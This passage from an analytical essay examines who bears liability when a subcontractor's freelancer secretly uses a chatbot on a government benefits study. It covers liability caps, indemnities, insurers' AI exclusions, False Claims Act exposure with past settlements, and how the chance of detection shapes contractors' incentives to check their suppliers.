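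Tillipman was writing about a vendor that wanted to limit its customer, whereas the agency in the benefits study wants to limit its suppliers. Both face much the same difficulty because they rely on a promise about computers that somebody else runs. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited two uses of Claude, but the company couldn't see the prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so it was no better able to check on the Pentagon than the agency is to check on the freelancer.

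The best reply is that a contract can also provide the means of checking. OpenAI said that under its Pentagon agreement its models would run only in the cloud, where its own staff and software could monitor their use. Tillipman accepted that this might be the most meaningful protection available, since it can stop a forbidden use while it is happening. She doubted that it would last, because the Pentagon's strategy calls for models without such constraints and a competitor could offer one. Monitoring is easier to secure when the customer is buying services. The agency can make the remote desktop a condition of the work, and a consulting firm that wants the contract will probably agree.

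Tillipman wanted Congress and the courts to settle the largest questions, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. But a statute wouldn't make it easier to detect a freelancer using a chatbot on a personal laptop. A regulator might be able to demand records from the chatbot company, but it would first need a reason to suspect the freelancer.

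## Who pays when a lower tier breaks the duty?

Suppose thieves get into the freelancer's chatbot account and post the interview notes online. The agency spends $300,000 on investigators, lawyers, letters to claimants and repeat interviews. It has no contract with the freelancer, who has only $10,000 in savings, so it first tries to recover the money from the consulting firm.

### How the loss moves down the chain

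A party that breaks a contract normally owes damages, meaning enough money to put the other side where it would have been without the breach. The agency claims $300,000 from the consulting firm, the firm claims from the analytics company, and the analytics company claims from the freelancer. If everyone could pay in full, the freelancer would bear the whole loss.

Most commercial contracts prevent this with a liability cap, a limit on what one party can recover from the other. Companies often set it at the fees paid under the contract. In this example, the firm's contract with the agency caps liability at $1 million, and the analytics company's contract with the firm caps it at $100,000. The freelancer's agreement has no cap, but the freelancer's savings limit recovery in the same way. The table shows who finally bears the $300,000 on these terms, and what happens if one thing changes.

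| Situation | Agency | Consulting firm | Analytics company | Freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms as described, everyone solvent | $0 | $200,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| The firm's cap is $150,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| The analytics company is insolvent | $0 | $300,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The firm promised only "best efforts" and made them | $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The party making a claim bears any loss above the cap. A supplier's insolvency has much the same effect as a cap near zero, because the firm has to share what's left with other creditors and may recover a few cents on the dollar. In the last row, the firm hasn't broken its contract, so it owes the agency nothing and has no loss to pass on to the analytics company.

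The leak left the agency with bills it could show a court. If the freelancer had used the chatbot without a leak, the agency would struggle to put a figure on its loss. Deloitte's refund of about 22% of its fee in Australia is a rough guide to what a customer might get, but Deloitte's report contained errors anyone could check.

### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, and it is most useful when outsiders sue. If claimants sued the agency over the leaked notes, an indemnity from the consulting firm would typically cover the agency's legal costs and any settlement. It protects the agency only up to what the firm can pay, and the liability cap usually applies to it unless the parties agree otherwise. Customers with enough bargaining power ask for a separate, higher cap for data breaches.

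Large AI developers offer indemnities, but mostly against copyright claims. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI tools, and OpenAI made a similar promise two months later. These promises would help a consulting firm whose report contained somebody else's text, but not one whose supplier had put confidential notes into the model. The freelancer's personal account wouldn't qualify in any case.

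Small companies usually have to accept the developer's terms. The law firm Baker Botts, writing about GSA's proposed clause, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells to the Department of Veterans Affairs and depends on an AI provider's click-through agreement. If the provider broke the training ban, the company would be liable to the government but could recover from the provider only what its standard terms allowed.

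Outsiders rarely see the liability caps in private AI contracts, so it is hard to say what cap is typical. Even Okta's published template left the amount to each customer's main agreement.

### Insurance that excludes AI

The consulting firm would probably ask its insurer to cover the $200,000 it couldn't recover. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so a claim involving AI could be covered because nobody had excluded it. Fenwick, a law firm, compares this with hacking losses, which insurers first covered by default, then excluded, and eventually covered through separate cyber policies.

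In January 2026 ISO, a Verisk company that drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's descriptions. The broadest exclusion removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes some invasions of privacy. The third excludes injury and damage from products and completed work.

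These forms may not affect the consulting firm much, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and damage, and the firm's loss is a bill from its customer. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, is the more usual policy for such a loss. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies and for company directors' cover. According to Insurance Journal, it excludes the policyholder's own use of AI, any breach of a legal duty concerning AI, and a failure to identify content that a third party made with AI. A consulting firm with this exclusion would have no cover if it passed on themes that a subcontractor's freelancer had taken from a chatbot.

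The standard definition of generative AI is also broad. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes it as covering any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text. GSA's clause covers only large language models, so a speech model outside that clause could still fall within the insurer's exclusion. In a presentation reported in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, Insuraviews speakers said the definitions don't distinguish a company's own AI tools from those of third parties, and predicted a "broad sweep" when claims come in.

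Insuraviews also found that state regulators had approved over 41% of filings for these exclusions and rejected less than 1%. A filing only permits an insurer to use the wording. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected most lines of cover to get some version of an AI exclusion quickly, but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risks instead.

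Other policies may still pay. Jones Day (2026) suggests that cyber and technology errors and omissions policies may cover privacy and data risks from biometric technology, which might include voice recordings. But an insurer could argue that a cyber policy covers only break-ins, not an upload by someone who had permission to read the notes.

An insurer that charges extra for AI use needs to know how much of it is used, so it will probably ask the consulting firm which AI its suppliers use. The firm may answer more carefully than it would answer the agency, because a false answer can give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

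### False claims on public money

If the agency spends federal money, the consulting firm and its suppliers may also be liable under the False Claims Act. The act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal funds or causes someone else to submit one, so it can apply to a subcontractor that has no contract with the government. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim, about $14,300 to $28,600 in 2025. A contractual cap between two companies doesn't limit what either owes the government under the act.

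The penalties can be nearly as large as the damages. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a judgment of about $31 million in March against a salesman accused of referring patients to a pharmacy in exchange for kickbacks. The judgment included $16.3 million in tripled damages and $14.7 million in penalties.

Whistleblowers who sue on the government's behalf typically receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026).

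The freelancer's upload wouldn't by itself make the consulting firm liable. Mayer Brown (2026) reported that Brenna Jenny, a Justice Department official, said in January 2026 that the department's cyber-fraud cases are "not about data breaches" but are "premised on misrepresentations". The firm would risk liability if it learned of the upload and then certified that nobody on the project had used AI. It would also be at risk if it signed that statement without asking anyone, because "knowingly" also covers reckless disregard for the truth.

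The government must show that the false statement was material, meaning roughly that it mattered to the decision to pay. An agency that kept paying after learning about the AI would weaken the government's case.

### Who paid, and how the government found out

The settlement closest to the benefits study involved a prime contractor and its subcontractor. In May 2021 New York State hired the consulting firm Guidehouse to run a federally funded rent-relief programme, and Guidehouse hired Nan McKay and Associates for the online application system. The two firms shared responsibility for security testing before launch, and both admitted that they hadn't completed it, according to the Justice Department's *Consulting Companies to Pay $11.3M for Failing to Comply with Cybersecurity Requirements*. The site opened on June 1, and the state shut it down 12 hours later after finding applicants' personal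 information on the internet.

Guidehouse paid $7.6 million and Nan McKay paid $3.7 million. The state discovered the leak within hours, but the federal investigation began with a whistleblower suit from a company owned by a former Guidehouse employee. That company received $1,949,250, about 17% of the combined payments.

Klein, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Contractors Settle Cyber Fraud Claims Alleging Ignored Security Measures*, concluded that contractors need to oversee the security work they delegate. Guidehouse's share of about two-thirds fits that advice, although other factors may have affected the split. Guidehouse also admitted that it briefly stored personal information in an outside cloud program without the state's permission, in breach of its contract. The freelancer did something similar with the notes, but in this case it was the prime contractor.

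In 2025 the defence company Raytheon and Nightwing, which had acquired one of its businesses, agreed to pay $8.4 million in a settlement with no finding of liability. According to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*, the allegation was that Raytheon had used an internal development system without the required security controls for work on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts. A former Raytheon director of engineering had brought the case and received $1,512,000, or 18% of the settlement.

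The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Price of Fraud* says Nightwing was included in the settlement because it had inherited the business, though it played no part in the alleged violations. A company that buys a subcontractor can therefore take on liability for the subcontractor's earlier false statements. The same article puts restitution at $4.2 million and describes the rest as interest. Since the total is exactly twice the restitution, it looks more like double damages, a common basis for settling these cases.

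Two defence cases followed in 2026. LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, paid $507,144. It had given itself a perfect security score of 110, but a 2024 government audit found that its real score was negative. In November the aerospace company ILC Dover agreed to pay $13 million, as Starks (2026) reported in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*. Its parent company did not admit liability and said it had fixed the problems before settling.

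No settlement so far seems to concern a supplier that hid its use of AI, and none of those that Gibson Dunn summarises from the first half of 2026 is about AI. In one, though, the government alleged, among other things, that a wireless company had failed to screen, train or supervise its outside sales agents. The company agreed to pay more than $17 million over improper broadband subsidies.

The nearest AI case came in August 2026, when a contract appeals board found that a contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute (Robles, 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*). The suspected conduct is ordinary forgery, with AI as the tool, and the board's finding was not a False Claims Act settlement.

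Fina and Suzor (2025) point out in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal years 2022 and 2023. More spending should eventually produce more claims, though Fina and Suzor's law firm, Miller Shah, represents whistleblowers and would benefit from those claims.

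Whistleblowers filed nearly 1,300 suits in fiscal 2025, up from about 980 the year before, according to Gibson Dunn. But the Justice Department attributes more than 45% of the suits filed since fiscal 2024 to data miners, who search public records for signs of fraud. Public records can show that a clinic billed for too many scans, but not that someone used a model to write up an interview. To learn that, the government would need an insider like the ones in the Guidehouse and Raytheon cases.

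Whistleblower suits may also become harder to bring. The Justice Department has encouraged prosecutors to dismiss more of them, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026). A federal judge in Florida has accepted the argument that these suits are unconstitutional, although most district courts have rejected it (Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims*, 2026).

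### A prime contractor that can't check

Tillipman warned that under GSA's March draft, a whistleblower might sue the prime contractor over a developer's conduct that the prime couldn't verify. She traced this risk to several parts of the draft, including its certifications, disclosure and reporting duties, and open-ended performance standards.

Her concern is fair, but the word "knowingly" gives the prime some protection. A prime that asked the vendor sensible questions, received a false attestation and passed it on in good faith would have a reasonable defence. Defending the case could still cost a small company more than the contract was worth, so it might settle anyway.

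GSA's final clause lowers this risk. The prime has to use best efforts to vet its subcontractors, so its statement that it complied is false only if it didn't make those efforts. The prime can know that much more easily than it can know what a developer does with recordings. Will reports that GSA also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs (the costs of taking a system out of service) after a termination for cause. The cap is 25% of the affected task or delivery order. If the agency had ordered the call-centre assistant for $400,000, the consulting firm would owe at most $100,000 for removing it.

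That cap applies only to decommissioning. The agency may have other claims, for example over leaked calls, and the cap doesn't limit liability under the False Claims Act. The government can also suspend use of the LLM at any time, so the firm could lose revenue without a court deciding who was at fault.

### What a small chance of detection does to a cap

Suppose the analytics company promised the consulting firm human typists but secretly used a machine transcription service, which saved it $20,000. Its contract has the $100,000 cap. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected cost of cheating is $5,000, so the company is $15,000 better off on average.

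The two balance when the chance of detection is $20,000 divided by $100,000, or 20%. The consulting firm could instead keep detection at 5% and raise the cap to $400,000, but that would work only if the analytics company could pay that much and the firm could prove that much loss. The table shows how the balance point changes with what getting caught actually costs.

| What getting caught costs the analytics company | Amount | Chance of detection needed |
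|---|---|---|
| The firm can prove only a modest loss | $30,000 | 67% |
| The company has few assets | $60,000 | 33% |
| The full cap | $100,000 | 20% |
| False Claims Act, lowest penalties | $232,000 | 9% |
| The full cap and $300,000 of lost future profit | $400,000 | 5% |
| False Claims Act, highest penalties | $403,000 | 5% |

The False Claims Act rows are based on a government overpayment of $20,000, which triples to $60,000, and 12 monthly invoices from the consulting firm, each of which counts as a false claim. Penalties make up most of the total. These rows apply only if the government could prove the analytics company knew its false promise would affect those invoices, and if someone would bring a case this small.

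The prospect of losing future business can encourage honesty as much as the threat of a lawsuit. An analytics company that relies on the consulting firm for years of work has a good reason to be honest even if its liability cap is low. The freelancer has less reason, because they may never work for the same client again.

A whistleblower's reward raises the chance of detection as well as the cost of a breach. At the lower False Claims Act figure, a project manager who knew about the machine transcripts could receive roughly $35,000 to $70,000 for reporting them. The reward can't raise the chance of catching the freelancer, because nobody else knows about the chatbot.

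### Can liability at the top replace visibility below?

Making the consulting firm liable for its suppliers is meant to give it a reason to watch them, but whether it does depends on the same chance of detection. Suppose the firm believes that one project in five involves undisclosed AI use lower in the chain, and that each case the agency discovers would cost the firm $200,000 after recoveries. With a 5% chance of detection, its expected cost is $2,000 per project. If locked-down remote desktops and supplier checks cost $10,000 per project, the firm will skip them and add $2,000 to its price.

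In that case the agency is paying for a kind of insurance, and it still doesn't know which AI handled the interviews. If detection rose to 50%, the firm's expected cost would be $20,000 and the checks would be worth buying. So I think making the top firm liable mostly leads it to add the risk to its price when breaches are easy to hide, and to check its subcontractors when breaches are likely to come out anyway. New York's rent-relief site leaked within 12 hours, so Guidehouse had good reason to test it but didn't, which suggests that firms don't always weigh these costs well.

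The best argument for liability at the top is that the firm can find out what its subcontractors are doing more easily than the agency can. It chose the analytics company, can read its invoices and can refuse to hire it again. Contractors responding to the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic asked their suppliers for more than the government had required, because they had to vouch in writing for everyone below them. The incentive worked partly because the question was narrow and had a deadline.

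Heavy liability can also discourage a firm from asking its suppliers about AI, because it may have to report the answers, and a report may lead to a claim. The Justice Department gives companies credit for coming forward, and Gibson Dunn lists several 2026 settlements in which it did so. A contract can also encourage disclosure by applying the liability cap only to AI use that the supplier disclosed. The analytics company's liability would then be capped for the machine transcripts it declared but unlimited for those it hid. Even with unlimited liability, though, a company with $60,000 in assets can pay only $60,000.
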